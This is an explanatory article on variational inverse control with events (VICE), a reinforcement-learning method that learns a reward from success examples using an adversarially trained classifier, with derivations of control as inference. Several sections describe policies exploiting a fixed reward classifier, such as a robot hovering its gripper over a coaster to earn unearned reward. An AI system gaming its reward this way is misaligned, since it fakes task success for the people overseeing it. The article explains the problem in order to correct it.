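# Variational inverse control with events (VICE): learning a reward from success examples with an adversarial classifier

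## Using success examples in place of a hand-written reward

Variational inverse control with events (VICE) is a method in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Normally a programmer writes the formula for that reward. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) replaces the formula with a classifier, a neural network that learns from examples to recognise states in which the task is done. The user supplies examples of the finished task instead of writing a reward.

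### A mug, a coaster and a camera

A mug-pushing task in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) illustrates most of what the method has to deal with. A robot arm had to push a mug across a table until the mug sat completely within a coaster, and the mug started somewhere different in each trial. The learning algorithm received only a colour image of 84 by 84 pixels, without even the arm's joint angles, and output a gripper movement for each image.

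Reinforcement learning models this task as a Markov decision process. At time step $t$, the world is in state $s_t$, the agent takes action $a_t$, and the world moves to a new state with probability $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The algorithm does not know these dynamics in advance. In the mug example, they are the physics of a gripper pushing the mug across a table.

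A camera image captures only part of the state, since the arm can hide the mug and a single frame doesn't show velocity. Santana (2025), in *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, distinguishes the full state from the agent's observation of it, then uses the observation as the state and accepts some loss of performance. Work on VICE does the same, so a "state" there is often just an image.

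The agent's policy, written $\pi(a\mid s)$, gives the probability of each action in each state. After every action comes a reward, a single number, and the agent's aim is a high expected return, which is the sum of future rewards with later ones counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward of 1 at every step forever adds up to 10, while a single reward of 1 that comes twenty steps late is worth about 0.12. Learning adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. Because this procedure is the same for every task, everything specific to the task, such as the mug and the coaster, has to come in through the reward.

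And the reward is where the trouble starts. A person sees at a glance whether the mug is on the coaster, but a program gets 21,168 numbers (84 × 84 pixels, three colours) and has to work it out. In a simulator this is easy. For a similar simulated task, in which an arm pushes a cylinder to a target, Fu and colleagues give a typical engineered reward:

$$r = -0.2\,\lVert x_{\text{block}} - x_{\text{arm}}\rVert - \lVert x_{\text{block}} - x_{\text{goal}}\rVert$$

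The first term rewards moving the arm to the object, and the second rewards moving the object to the goal. Both need $x_{\text{block}}$, the object's position, which is available in a simulator but not directly from a camera. On a real robot, somebody must build a vision system to find the object or fit sensors. Singh and colleagues list what earlier projects used: thermal cameras to track fluids, motion capture to track objects, and an accelerometer to tell whether a door had opened. Each new task needs its own equipment. Needing a separate perception system also defeats much of the point of learning directly from pixels.

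A simpler reward is 1 when the mug is on the coaster and 0 otherwise. This still requires a way to detect when the mug is on the coaster, and an arm that moves nearly at random may go a very long time without getting a reward of 1 to learn from.

### Rewards, demonstrations and success examples

Even with perfect sensors, a programmer can write a reward that favors behavior they didn't intend. In a textbook example that Fu and colleagues repeat, a vacuum-cleaning robot rewarded for picking up dirt can score very well by dumping the dirt on the floor and picking it up again.

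Demonstrations avoid the need for a hand-written formula. A person steers the arm through the whole push, by remote control or by taking hold of it, and the algorithm either copies the actions or infers a reward that would explain them (the latter is inverse reinforcement learning). This is demanding, because the person must know how to do the task with that particular robot. Someone guiding an arm by hand can also take it along a path whose speeds and accelerations the robot's own policy cannot reproduce, a problem that Johannsmeier and Narang (2026) still report in *PAKT*, a system for industrial assembly. Singh and colleagues make the more basic objection that a demonstration shows the robot how to do the task, when the appeal of reinforcement learning is that the robot finds this out for itself.

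A success example is a state or image in which the task has already succeeded. For the mug task, a person puts the mug on the coaster, photographs it, shifts it a little and photographs it again. Fu and colleagues write that a demonstrator has to show *how* to solve the task, while someone giving examples of the outcome only shows *what* the task is. The photographs don't show whether to push the mug from the left or from behind, or how hard.

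A collection of such pictures can also show that several outcomes count as success, which a single target image can't. The mug may sit slightly off centre, with its handle pointing in any direction. Singh and colleagues give the example of a bookshelf with several empty slots, where a robot trying to match one picture would ignore a nearer slot that is just as good.

The photographs include no failures and don't show how close an unsuccessful attempt came to succeeding. Any method that learns a reward from them has to get this information from another source.

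### The fixed classifier

The straightforward approach is to find some failures and train a classifier once, before reinforcement learning begins. Fu and colleagues used this as their baseline. The user's success examples are the positives. For negatives, they ran a policy that acted at random and kept the states it visited, in about the same number as the positives. The classifier learns from the two piles to output $p(y=1\mid s)$, the probability that state $s$ is a success. Its weights then stay as they are, and the agent trains on the reward

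$$r(s) = \log p(y=1\mid s).$$

This reward is never positive. An image that the classifier rates at 0.01 gives a reward of −4.6, one at 0.5 gives −0.69, and one at 0.99 gives −0.01, so the agent loses least by reaching a high-rated state quickly and staying there. The logarithm comes from a model that treats success as a random event. Singh and colleagues mention that it is also useful in practice, because log-probabilities often rise smoothly as the agent nears the goal, which gives the agent some credit for partial progress.

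Robotics researchers still routinely use success classifiers. For example, Johannsmeier and Narang give their robot a reward of 1 whenever a learned classifier's output exceeds 0.85, and 0 otherwise.

### How a policy exploits it

The negative examples are the weak point. On their project page, Fu and colleagues say that anyone who trains such a classifier must decide which negatives to use and how to balance them against the positives. The mug shows why these decisions are hard to make well (the scene and numbers that follow are invented).

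A random policy jerks the arm about near its starting position. It seldom touches the mug and rarely reaches the coaster, so nearly every negative image shows a bare coaster. In every positive image, a mug covers the coaster. The rules "no bare coaster visible" and "mug on coaster" both separate the negatives from the positives perfectly. Training gives the classifier no reason to prefer the second rule, because both rules classify every image in the data the same way.

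As the agent learns, the gripper at some point drifts over the coaster and hides part of it. The classifier's output rises, which raises the reward, and the learning algorithm makes that movement more likely. After many repetitions, the policy learns to hold the gripper directly above the coaster without touching the mug. No training image looked like this, but the classifier's rule still gives it a high output.

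The agent can earn a higher return by covering the coaster with its gripper than by putting the mug there, even if the classifier scores the real success higher. Suppose the classifier gives 0.01 to ordinary views of the table, 0.97 to the parked gripper and 0.99 to the mug on its coaster, and a trial lasts 50 steps. If parking the gripper takes 5 steps, the undiscounted return, summing log probabilities, is about 5 × (−4.6) + 45 × (−0.03), or −24. If pushing the mug onto the coaster takes 20 steps, the return is about −92. Further training does not correct this, because the classifier no longer changes.

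Classifier exploitation occurs when the policy reaches states that the classifier wrongly scores as successes. Unlike ordinary classification errors, these are not a random sample. A classifier could be right on 99.9 per cent of the images a random policy produces, and the policy would still move towards the states wrongly scored as successes, because they give unearned reward. The harmful errors are nearly all false positives, as Singh and colleagues observe, since an agent that seeks high scores has no reason to visit a state with a mistakenly low one.

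Larger models still have this problem. *Robometer* (2026) reports that an earlier general-purpose reward model often gave its top score when a robot in a cluttered scene handled the wrong object. In *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026), policies trained against frozen visual rewards learn behaviors such as opening the wrong drawer.

Adding negatives by hand does not reliably stop a policy from exploiting the classifier. A person who noticed the parked gripper could photograph it, label it a failure and retrain the classifier, but the next policy might knock the coaster off the table, which also leaves no bare coaster in view. Singh and colleagues conclude that a fixed classifier can avoid being exploited only if its negatives cover the entire state space. This is infeasible for camera images, because the arm, mug, coaster and lighting all vary continuously and in combination. It is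 also hard to choose the useful negatives in advance, because they are the failures that a future policy will reach. Those failures depend on the classifier, which depends on the negatives used to train it. Having a person judge every image during training would avoid this problem, but a run produces tens or hundreds of thousands of images.

### The VICE loop

VICE runs the current policy and uses the states it visits as negative examples for the classifier. It trains the classifier to distinguish these states from the user's success examples, then trains the policy on a reward computed from the updated classifier. It repeats these steps as the policy learns.

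With VICE, parking the gripper over the coaster earns a high reward only briefly. As the policy does this more often, images of the parked gripper accumulate among the classifier's negative examples, and the classifier's output for them drops. The policy then has to try something else, even if no one anticipated the exploit.

But when the policy does put the mug on the coaster, those images are also added to the negatives, and the classifier is then trained to reject the outcome the user asked for. This doesn't necessarily make the method fail. The explanation depends on what two networks converge to when they are trained against each other, and that theory comes from work on image generation.

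### Adversarial training and two measures of difference

Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, introduced the idea in 2014. A generator network $G$ turns random noise $z$ into samples, for instance pictures of faces. A second network, the discriminator $D$, receives a mixture of real and generated samples and outputs the probability that a given one is real. They compare the pair to counterfeiters and police. Both networks work on the same quantity, which $D$ tries to raise and $G$ to lower:

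$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim p_{\text{data}}}[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim p_z}[\log(1 - D(G(z)))]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average. For any given generator, the best discriminator outputs the real data's share of the combined density at each point. For example, it outputs 0.75 where a sample is three times as common in the real data as in the generated data. When the two distributions are identical, it outputs 0.5 everywhere and can do no better than chance at telling them apart.

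In VICE, the success examples serve as the real data, the policy is the generator, and the classifier, now trained adversarially, is the discriminator. This partly addresses the worry about the mug. The classifier gives 0.5, not 0, to an image that appears equally often among the examples and in the policy's own trials, while its output for a parked gripper, which never appears among the examples, falls towards 0. In image generation, Goodfellow's generator learns from gradients that flow back through the discriminator. But a robot's actions pass through a physical world that the algorithm cannot differentiate, so the policy has to learn from the discriminator's score by reinforcement learning.

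What the two sides are matching is a pair of distributions over states. Write $\rho_E(s)$ for how often each state occurs among the success examples and $\rho_\pi(s)$ for how often the policy visits it. The usual measure of the gap between two distributions $P$ and $Q$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which Santana describes as the information lost when $Q$ stands in for $P$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\,\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

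The divergence is zero when the two distributions are identical and positive otherwise, and its value depends on their order. Suppose the examples show the mug on the left and right halves of the coaster equally often, while the policy leaves it on the left nine times in ten. With the examples as $P$ the divergence is 0.51; with the policy as $P$ it is 0.37. The first order gives the largest penalty when the policy rarely produces outcomes that appear in the examples, and the divergence is infinite if the policy never produces one of them. The reverse order penalizes a policy for producing outcomes that the examples do not contain.

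The Jensen–Shannon divergence removes the asymmetry. As *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) explains, it compares both distributions with a shared one that lies between them, their equal mixture $M = \tfrac12(P+Q)$:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q) = \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

For the mug, the result is 0.10 in either order. The value cannot exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69, even for distributions that don't overlap.

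The original adversarial game is based on this second divergence. Goodfellow and colleagues proved that, against the best possible discriminator, the generator's objective equals twice the Jensen–Shannon divergence minus $\log 4$, and is lowest only when the generated distribution matches the data exactly. The proof assumes a generator that can represent any distribution, and they note that it does not carry over to actual networks. What an adversarial method minimises also depends largely on how it turns the discriminator's output into a training signal. Fu and colleagues reward the policy with the log-odds, $\log D - \log(1-D)$, and arrive at a KL divergence instead.

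## The derivation, part one: control as inference about events

The KL divergence in VICE comes from control as inference, which treats choosing actions as a probability calculation. One assumes that the task has succeeded and works out which actions would then have been likely, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning one looks for the actions that bring the most reward. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives the standard account, and VICE, which Levine co-wrote, extends the idea.

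### A model that contains the event

In a trial of $T$ steps, a trajectory $\tau$ is the sequence of states and actions $s_1, a_1, \dots, s_T, a_T$. Control as inference adds an event variable $e_t$ at each step to the usual model of how states and actions follow one another. This variable equals 1 if the desired event happens at step $t$ and 0 otherwise, and the probability that it equals 1 depends only on the current state and action. In the mug task, $e_t = 1$ would mean that the mug is on the coaster at step $t$.

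The agent needs only the probability $p(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)$ and never has to observe $e_t$ itself. A formula gives this probability for now, and VICE later learns it from success examples. Fu and colleagues think this setup suits real tasks better, since a vacuum-cleaning robot, for example, isn't told when the room is clean and has to estimate whether it is.

One definition connects events to rewards:

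$$\log p(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t)$$

The fixed classifier's reward, $\log p(y=1\mid s)$, already had this form. Such a reward is never positive, but any reward with an upper limit can be put in this form by subtracting its maximum.

The model also needs a prior over actions, $p(a_t\mid s_t)$, which describes how the agent would act before we condition on the event. Both derivations assume this prior is uniform. A different prior would only add a term to the reward.

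Now suppose that the event happened at every step, written $e_{1:T}=1$. Bayes' rule gives the probability of each trajectory in the light of that fact:

$$p(\tau\mid e_{1:T}=1) \;\propto\; \Big[p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\Big]\exp\Big(\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)\Big)$$

The bracket is the probability that the dynamics would produce these states from these actions. The exponential is the product of the event probabilities along the trajectory. If the dynamics are deterministic, the bracket is the same for every possible trajectory, and one extra unit of reward makes a trajectory $e \approx 2.7$ times as probable.

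### Backward messages and the soft Bellman equations

A robot needs a policy, though, and not a ranking of whole trajectories. To get one, define the backward message, the probability that the event happens at every remaining step, given the present state and action:

$$\beta(s_t,a_t) = p(e_{t:T}=1\mid s_t,a_t)$$

At the last step this is just $p(e_T=1\mid s_T,a_T)$. At any earlier step, the event must happen now and then at every later step. Once the state and action are known, these two things are independent, so their probabilities multiply:

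$$\beta(s_t,a_t) = p(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)\;\mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\big[\beta(s_{t+1})\big]$$

The message for a state alone averages over the actions that the prior might pick:

$$\beta(s_t) = \int \beta(s_t,a_t)\,p(a_t\mid s_t)\,da_t$$

Starting at $t=T$ and working backwards, these two lines give every message. Taking logarithms turns them into something that a reinforcement learning researcher would recognise. Let $Q(s_t,a_t)=\log\beta(s_t,a_t)$, and let $V(s_t)$ be $\log\beta(s_t)$ without the constant that comes from the uniform prior. (The constant adds the same amount to every action's value over a fixed number of steps, so it can't change the policy.) Then

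$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \log \mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\big[e^{V(s_{t+1})}\big]$$

$$V(s_t) = \log\int e^{Q(s_t,a_t)}\,da_t$$

In the Bellman equations of standard reinforcement learning, an action's value is its immediate reward plus the value of the state it leads to, and a state's value is the value of its best action. Here a "soft" maximum over the action values replaces the value of the best action. If two actions are available, with values −1 and −3, the state's value $V$ is −0.87, slightly above the hard maximum of −1. If their values are −10 and −30, the soft and hard maximums are practically equal.

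The policy follows from one more use of Bayes' rule. The probability of an action, given that the event happens from now on, is

$$\pi(a_t\mid s_t) = p(a_t\mid s_t, e_{t:T}=1) = \exp\big(Q(s_t,a_t)-V(s_t)\big)$$

If two actions have values −1 and −3, the policy takes the better one 88 per cent of the time. Every action has some chance of being chosen, but that chance falls exponentially as the action's value falls.

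### Trouble with random dynamics

The term $\log\mathbb{E}[e^{V}]$ causes a problem when an action can have several results. Suppose the robot has one choice left (the numbers here are invented). It can push the mug slowly, which always leaves it at the coaster's edge, where the event has probability 0.05. Or it can flick the mug across the table. One flick in ten puts it on the coaster, where the event is certain, and the other nine send it to the floor, where the event has probability 0.000045.

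The slow push leads to a state with $V=-3$. The flick leads to $V=0$ or $V=-10$, and

$$\log\big(0.1\times e^{0} + 0.9\times e^{-10}\big) = -2.3$$

Exact inference therefore makes the flick twice as likely as the push, although the average of $V$ after a flick is −9. Exponentiating before averaging lets one very good outcome outweigh the nine bad ones. Levine warns that such a policy may take extreme risks if there is some chance of a high reward.

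The reason is that conditioning on the event changes the dynamics as well as the actions. Given that the event happened, the posterior probability that the flick landed on the coaster is 0.9996, although the real probability is 0.1. Fu and colleagues write that the next state will "conspire" to make good outcomes more likely. Planning methods outside reinforcement learning have the same problem, and *Expected Free Energy-based Planning as Variational Inference* (2026) describes goal-conditioned posteriors in which favourable outcomes occur whatever the agent does.

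The posterior's prediction of what happens after a flick is plainly false, but choosing the flick is not necessarily optimistic. If the event probabilities are taken literally, the flick does make the event more likely, at 10 per cent against 5. The choice is reckless only by the standard of expected reward, under which a mug on the floor is much worse than a mug at the edge.

### Holding the dynamics fixed

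The repair is to approximate the posterior by a distribution that is not free to alter the dynamics. This is variational inference, in which one chooses a restricted family of distributions and looks for the member closest to the one wanted. (It is also where the "variational" in VICE comes from.) The family is

$$q(\tau) = p(s_1)\prod_{t=1}^{T-1} p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\prod_{t=1}^{T}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)$$

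The starting state and the transitions have their true probabilities, and only the policy $\pi$ can vary. Now minimise the KL divergence from $q(\tau)$ to $p(\tau\mid e_{1:T}=1)$. The divergence is an average of $\log q - \log p$. Both distributions contain the same initial and transition terms, which cancel, and what remains is

$$-D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(\tau)\,\|\,p(\tau\mid e_{1:T}=1)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{q}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t) + \mathcal{H}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid s_t)\big)\Big] + \text{const.}$$

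Here $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy, a measure of how spread out its action probabilities are. The agent should collect reward while keeping its actions as varied as it can, which is the objective of maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. Because the transition probabilities cancel, an algorithm can estimate the remaining terms from trials alone, without knowing those probabilities.

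Working backwards from the last step gives the corrected equations. At step $T$, the policy should maximise the average of $r - \log\pi$. That average equals $V(s_T)$ minus the KL divergence between $\pi$ and $\exp(r-V)$, so the best policy is $\exp(r-V)$ itself and the state is worth $V(s_T)$. Repeating the argument one step earlier, with the value of the next state now added in, leads to

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\big[V(s_{t+1})\big]$$

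with $V$ the same soft maximum as before. The only change is that a plain average has replaced the log of an average of exponentials. For the mug, the flick is now worth −9 and the push −3, and the policy pushes about 400 times as often as it flicks.

Other fields made the same correction in a different way. Brian Ziebart's 2010 thesis used causal entropy, which counts only the randomness in the policy. Ordinary entropy over trajectories also counts the randomness of the transitions, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the bias towards risk to this extra term. The two entropies agree when transitions are deterministic. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the optimism as an artifact of exact inference and corrects it by restricting inference to the true dynamics.

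By Jensen's inequality, the variational objective is only a lower bound, up to a constant, on the log-probability of the events, and the two can rank actions differently, as in the example of the flick and the push. Under random dynamics, VICE maximises an average log-probability plus entropy. This is a more cautious aim than maximising the probability that events happen, which is how Fu and colleagues introduce the method.

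How much this matters depends on how random the world is. Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024), in *What type of inference is planning?*, generated 5,000 small decision problems with controlled amounts of randomness and computed the best attainable result for each. Finding the single most probable trajectory worked well when there was little randomness. When there was a lot, the best method was one they had derived specifically for planning, in which the policy can react to whatever state turns up. Physics simulators are close to deterministic, so the correction probably made little difference to VICE's simulated robots, but it could matter more for a real robot handling a mug that sometimes tips over.

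*Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) raises a separate objection, that the "posterior" in this framework doesn't represent the agent's uncertainty about its environment. In the paper's example, one action gives a reward of 1, another gives either +2 or −2 on every try (the agent doesn't know which), and all the rest give slightly less than 1. A sensible agent tries the unknown action once and then knows which action is best. Under the inference framework, that action's estimated reward is 0, so the policy hardly ever picks it. With a hundred actions and equal weight on reward and entropy, it does so about once in 270 tries. Entropy makes behavior varied, but it doesn't direct the agent towards what it has yet to find out. If a robot has never got the mug near the coaster, the derivation doesn't help it get there, and any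 help has to come from the shape of the event probabilities.

### ALL, AT and ANY

So far the condition has been that the event happens at every step. Fu and colleagues call this the ALL query. Their main addition to the framework is to let a user condition on something else, which changes the query but not the model.

ALL suits tasks such as balancing on a unicycle or keeping a car from colliding, where a single lapse counts as failure. Its equations are the ones already derived, with $\log p(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)$ as the reward, so it is ordinary maximum-entropy reinforcement learning. New algorithms still usually start from ALL. For example, *FLAG* (2026), a method for training more expressive policies, starts by conditioning on the event at every step.

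The AT query conditions on the event happening at a given time $t^*$. The equations are again the same, except that the reward is $\log p(e_{t^*}=1\mid s,a)$ at $t^*$ and zero at every other step. This suits a task where a robot must be in a certain position when the trial ends, but what it does before then doesn't matter.

For most tasks with a goal, neither is quite what the user means. Nobody minds whether the mug arrives at step 20 or step 35, and it needn't have been on the coaster all along. The ANY query conditions on the event happening at least once. Its backward message is the probability that the event happens at some step from $t$ to $T$. Either it happens now, or it doesn't and happens later:

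$$\beta(s_t,a_t) = p(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t) + p(e_t=0\mid s_t,a_t)\;\mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\big[\beta(s_{t+1})\big]$$

In logarithms this becomes

$$Q(s_t,a_t) = \log\Big(p(e_t=1\mid s_t,a_t) + p(e_t=0\mid s_t,a_t)\,\mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\big[e^{V(s_{t+1})}\big]\Big)$$

In general, no reward function makes the standard Bellman equation produce this recursion, because the recursion does not simply add the present and the future. If the event is certain now, the second term vanishes and the future makes no difference, while if the event is impossible now, the result depends only on the future.

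Two paths, A and B, each have three steps. On path A, the event has probability 0.5 at every step. On path B, it has probability 0.01 at the first two steps and 0.95 at the third.

| Query | Path A | Path B | Better path |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALL | 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125 | 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.000095 | A |
| AT the last step | 0.5 | 0.95 | B |
| ANY | 1 − 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.875 | 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 × 0.05 = 0.951 | B |

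The recursion computes the ANY figures backward from the last step. For B, the last step contributes 0.95, the middle step raises this to 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.95 = 0.9505, and the first step raises it to 0.951. Path B resembles a robot that pushes the mug most of the way and then gets it properly onto the coaster. Path A resembles a robot that stays where the outcome is always doubtful. ALL penalizes B heavily for the steps it spends on the way.

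The two queries also differ in how strongly they favour one path. Path A is about 1,300 times as probable as B under ALL, while B is only 1.09 times as probable as A under ANY. A policy that matched the ANY posterior and had only these two options would pick B 52 per cent of the time. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that such a weak preference is typical of conditioning on success. In his example, one option succeeds 49.5 per cent of the time and the other 50.5 per cent. An agent that tries both equally and then copies its successes raises its success rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Exact conditioning never makes the policy worse, but it barely changes the policy when the actions have similar success rates.

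Practical algorithms get round this by putting a weight on the entropy term. Lowering the weight makes the policy favour the higher-reward path more strongly, and as the weight approaches zero, the solution approaches that of ordinary reinforcement learning. With a weight of 0.1, the odds for path B rise to about 2.3 to 1, and with 0.01 to about 4,000 to 1. Fu and colleagues used these two weights when they trained VICE.

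ANY also has a weakness when a classifier supplies the probabilities. The model treats $e_t$ at different steps as independent, given the states. A gripper that stays parked over the coaster for 50 steps, in a state rated at 0.1, therefore scores $1 - 0.9^{50}$, or 0.995, about as much as one that visits a state rated at 0.995 once. This would be right if 0.1 were the real chance of success at each step. But if it reflects the classifier's doubt about one unchanging picture, looking at that picture 50 times should not make success more likely.

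### Relation to first-exit problems

In a first-exit problem, the agent gets a reward of 1 on reaching the goal, which ends the trial. ANY contains this as a special case, where $p(e=1\mid s,a)$ is 1 at the goal and 0 everywhere else. Fu and colleagues then find that $Q$ is 0 wherever the agent can reach the goal and $-\infty$ wherever it can't. The corresponding values in the first-exit problem are 1 and 0, so both lead to the same policy. Strictly, this result requires deterministic dynamics and a hard maximum over later actions. If random actions would reach the goal half the time, the message is 0.5 and $Q$ is $\log 0.5 \approx -0.69$.

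In practice, a first-exit trial has to stop when the goal is reached, so something must detect that, whereas ANY needs only the probability of the event. But the ANY policy always acts as if the event still lay ahead, so Fu and colleagues call it a "seeking" policy. After succeeding, the agent should be indifferent, but it keeps trying to succeed again. They show how to correct for this by also tracking, forward in time, the probability that the event has already happened, and argue that the correction seldom matters because both policies behave identically until the first success.

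ANY still has a last step $T$, but in many goal-reaching tasks nobody knows in advance how long a trial will take. *On Solving a Stochastic Shortest-Path Markov Decision Process as Probabilistic Inference* (2021) derives an inference algorithm for problems whose length depends on when the agent reaches the goal.

Discounting also works differently under each query. For ALL, a discount factor of $\gamma$ is equivalent to a $1-\gamma$ chance at every step that the agent enters a final state where the reward is 0, meaning that the event is certain from then on. For ANY, the event must be impossible in the final state, because otherwise entering that state would count as success.

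To train a policy under ANY, Fu and colleagues again hold the true dynamics fixed. They score each completed trial with a sampled version of the recursion. With $c_t$ for the event's probability at step $t$ and $\hat Q_t$ for the score from that step onwards, this is

$$\hat Q_t = \log\Big(c_t + (1-c_t)\,e^{\hat Q_{t+1}}\Big)$$

They then shift the policy towards actions that came before high scores. They weight each action's score by the probability that the event had not happened yet, so actions late in a successful trial earn little credit. This estimate requires whole trials from the current policy, so it is on-policy and needs a lot of data.

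### The HalfCheetah and Lobber test

Fu and colleagues checked whether the choice of query changes behavior in two simulated tasks. In HalfCheetah, a running robot with six joints had to reach a target position. In Lobber, an arm had to throw a block to a target position. To keep errors in learned event probabilities from affecting the comparison, they set the probabilities by hand, using $e^{-d}$ for HalfCheetah and $e^{-d^2}$ for Lobber, where $d$ is the distance to the target. They trained a small neural network policy for 1,000 rounds under each query and ran five trials. The spread is in brackets.

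| Distance to the target | ANY | ALL | Random policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, average | 1.35 (0.20) | 1.33 (0.16) | 8.95 (5.37) |
| HalfCheetah, minimum | 0.97 (0.46) | 2.01 (0.48) | 5.41 (2.67) |
| Lobber, average | 0.61 (0.12) | 0.59 (0.11) | 0.93 (0.01) |
| Lobber, minimum | 0.25 (0.20) | 0.36 (0.21) | 0.91 (0.01) |

Average distances to the target were nearly the same, but ANY came closer at its closest point. The theory predicts this pattern. Each step spent away from the target lowers the reward under ALL, so the policy has reason to stay fairly close the whole time, whereas one very close approach is enough under ANY.

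This evidence is thin, though, so the case for ANY depends mostly on the algebra. The HalfCheetah figures for ALL can't both be right as labelled, because the minimum distance, 2.01, is larger than the average, 1.33. The Lobber figures are consistent with each other, but the two minimums differ by only 0.11, about half the spread of either one, and five trials are too few to tell that difference from noise.

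### Reaching a state at an unknown time

Three years later, Rudner, Pong and colleagues (2021), again including Levine, derived a different reward for the same problem of reaching an outcome no matter when, in *Outcome-Driven Reinforcement Learning via Variational Inference*. The user names a single goal state $g$, and the model conditions on the agent being in exactly that state at some later time, rather than on an event variable.

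If the arrival time is known, minimising the KL divergence with the true dynamics held fixed, as before, leaves only one reward, $\log p(g\mid s_t,a_t)$, at the last step before arrival. Here $p$ is the transition probability, so the reward is the log of the probability that taking action $a_t$ in state $s_t$ reaches the goal at the next step.

For an unknown arrival time, they add a second distribution for the variational method to fit. Let $q_t$ be its probability of arriving at the next step, given that the agent has not arrived before, and let $p_t$ be the prior probability of the same thing. The reward and value become

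$$r(s_t,a_t,g) = q_t\,\log p(g\mid s_t,a_t) - D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q_t\,\|\,p_t)$$

$$Q(s_t,a_t,g) = r(s_t,a_t,g) + (1-q_t)\;\mathbb{E}_{s_{t+1}}\big[V(s_{t+1},g)\big]$$

The factor $1-q_t$ takes the place of the usual discount factor, but the method computes it from the current value estimates. When the policy reached a state it could not recover from, the factor dropped, which in effect ended the trial early.

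This also removes the need for fresh trials. In the ANY objective, the logarithm is outside a sum over possible arrival times, so scoring one step requires the rest of the trial. A distribution over arrival times turns the log of a sum into a weighted sum of logs, which an algorithm can estimate from single stored transitions. Rudner and colleagues say the main advance of their method over VICE is that it is off-policy.

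VICE gets its reward from a classifier trained on many success examples, which estimates the probability that a state counts as success. Rudner and colleagues instead use a model of the dynamics, trained on the agent's own experience, to estimate the probability that the next state is $g$. Their method doesn't need a collection of success examples, negatives, or a second network trained against the policy.

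On six simulated navigation, walking and manipulation tasks, their algorithm did better than nearly every alternative, including hand-written rewards, though one of those was slightly faster on the simplest task. Fitting the arrival time was important on some tasks. When they used a fixed discount, the final distance to the goal rose from 19 to 53 per cent of its starting value when a robot pushed an object, and from 13 to 37 per cent when it turned a tap. The quality of the dynamics model hardly mattered. When they replaced it with a crude one that always predicts a next state near the present one, the final distance was 15 per cent on both tasks.

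With that crude model, $\log p(g\mid s,a)$ is the negative distance from the current state to the goal, up to a constant and a scale. Distance is a good reward when states are positions and joint angles, as the goals in these tests were. It is a poor reward for camera images, where moving the arm's shadow can change more pixels than moving the mug. A single $g$, like a single target picture, also allows only one outcome.

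## The derivation, part two: learning event probabilities with a classifier

So far, a formula has given the event probability $p(e=1\mid s,a)$. In VICE, a network with weights $\theta$ learns it from success examples. Fu and colleagues assume that these examples are random samples from $p(s,a\mid e=1)$, the distribution of states and actions given that the event has happened. Under this assumption, the user's photographs of the mug are a sample of successful states, and training should find event probabilities that make this sample likely.

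The examples condition in the opposite direction from what the agent needs. The agent needs to know how probable success is in a given state, while the examples show which states are common given success. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$p_\theta(s,a\mid e=1)=\frac{p_\theta(e=1\mid s,a)\;p(s,a)}{p_\theta(e=1)}$$

Here $p(s,a)$ is a reference distribution, which gives how often each state-action pair occurs before conditioning on success. The denominator is the average event probability under that reference, and it makes the conditional distribution sum to 1.

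### The likelihood and its gradient

Training maximises the average log-probability of the examples:

$$L(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim p_{\text{data}}}\big[\log p_\theta(s,a\mid e=1)\big]$$

If the reference distribution doesn't depend on $\theta$, only the event probability and the denominator matter for the gradient. The gradient of the log-denominator turns out to be an average over the model's own distribution, so

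$$\nabla_\theta L=\mathbb{E}_{p_{\text{data}}}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(e=1\mid s,a)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{p_\theta(s,a\mid e=1)}\big[\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(e=1\mid s,a)\big]$$

The first term raises the event probability at the examples. On its own, it would let the network output 1 for every image. The second term lowers the event probability wherever successes are likely under the current model.

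Suppose (with invented numbers) that only three images exist: an ordinary view of the table, the gripper parked over the coaster, and the mug on the coaster. The reference makes them equally common, and the network gives them event probabilities of 0.01, 0.5 and 0.5. The model's successes are then 1 per cent ordinary views, 49.5 per cent parked grippers and 49.5 per cent mugs. The user's examples all show the mug. The gradient with respect to each image's log-probability is the image's share of the examples minus its share of the model's successes, which gives −0.01, −0.495 and +0.505. So one update lowers the parked gripper's log-probability almost as much as it raises the mug's. It barely changes that of the ordinary view, which is already low and would make up nearly all of a fixed classifier's negatives.

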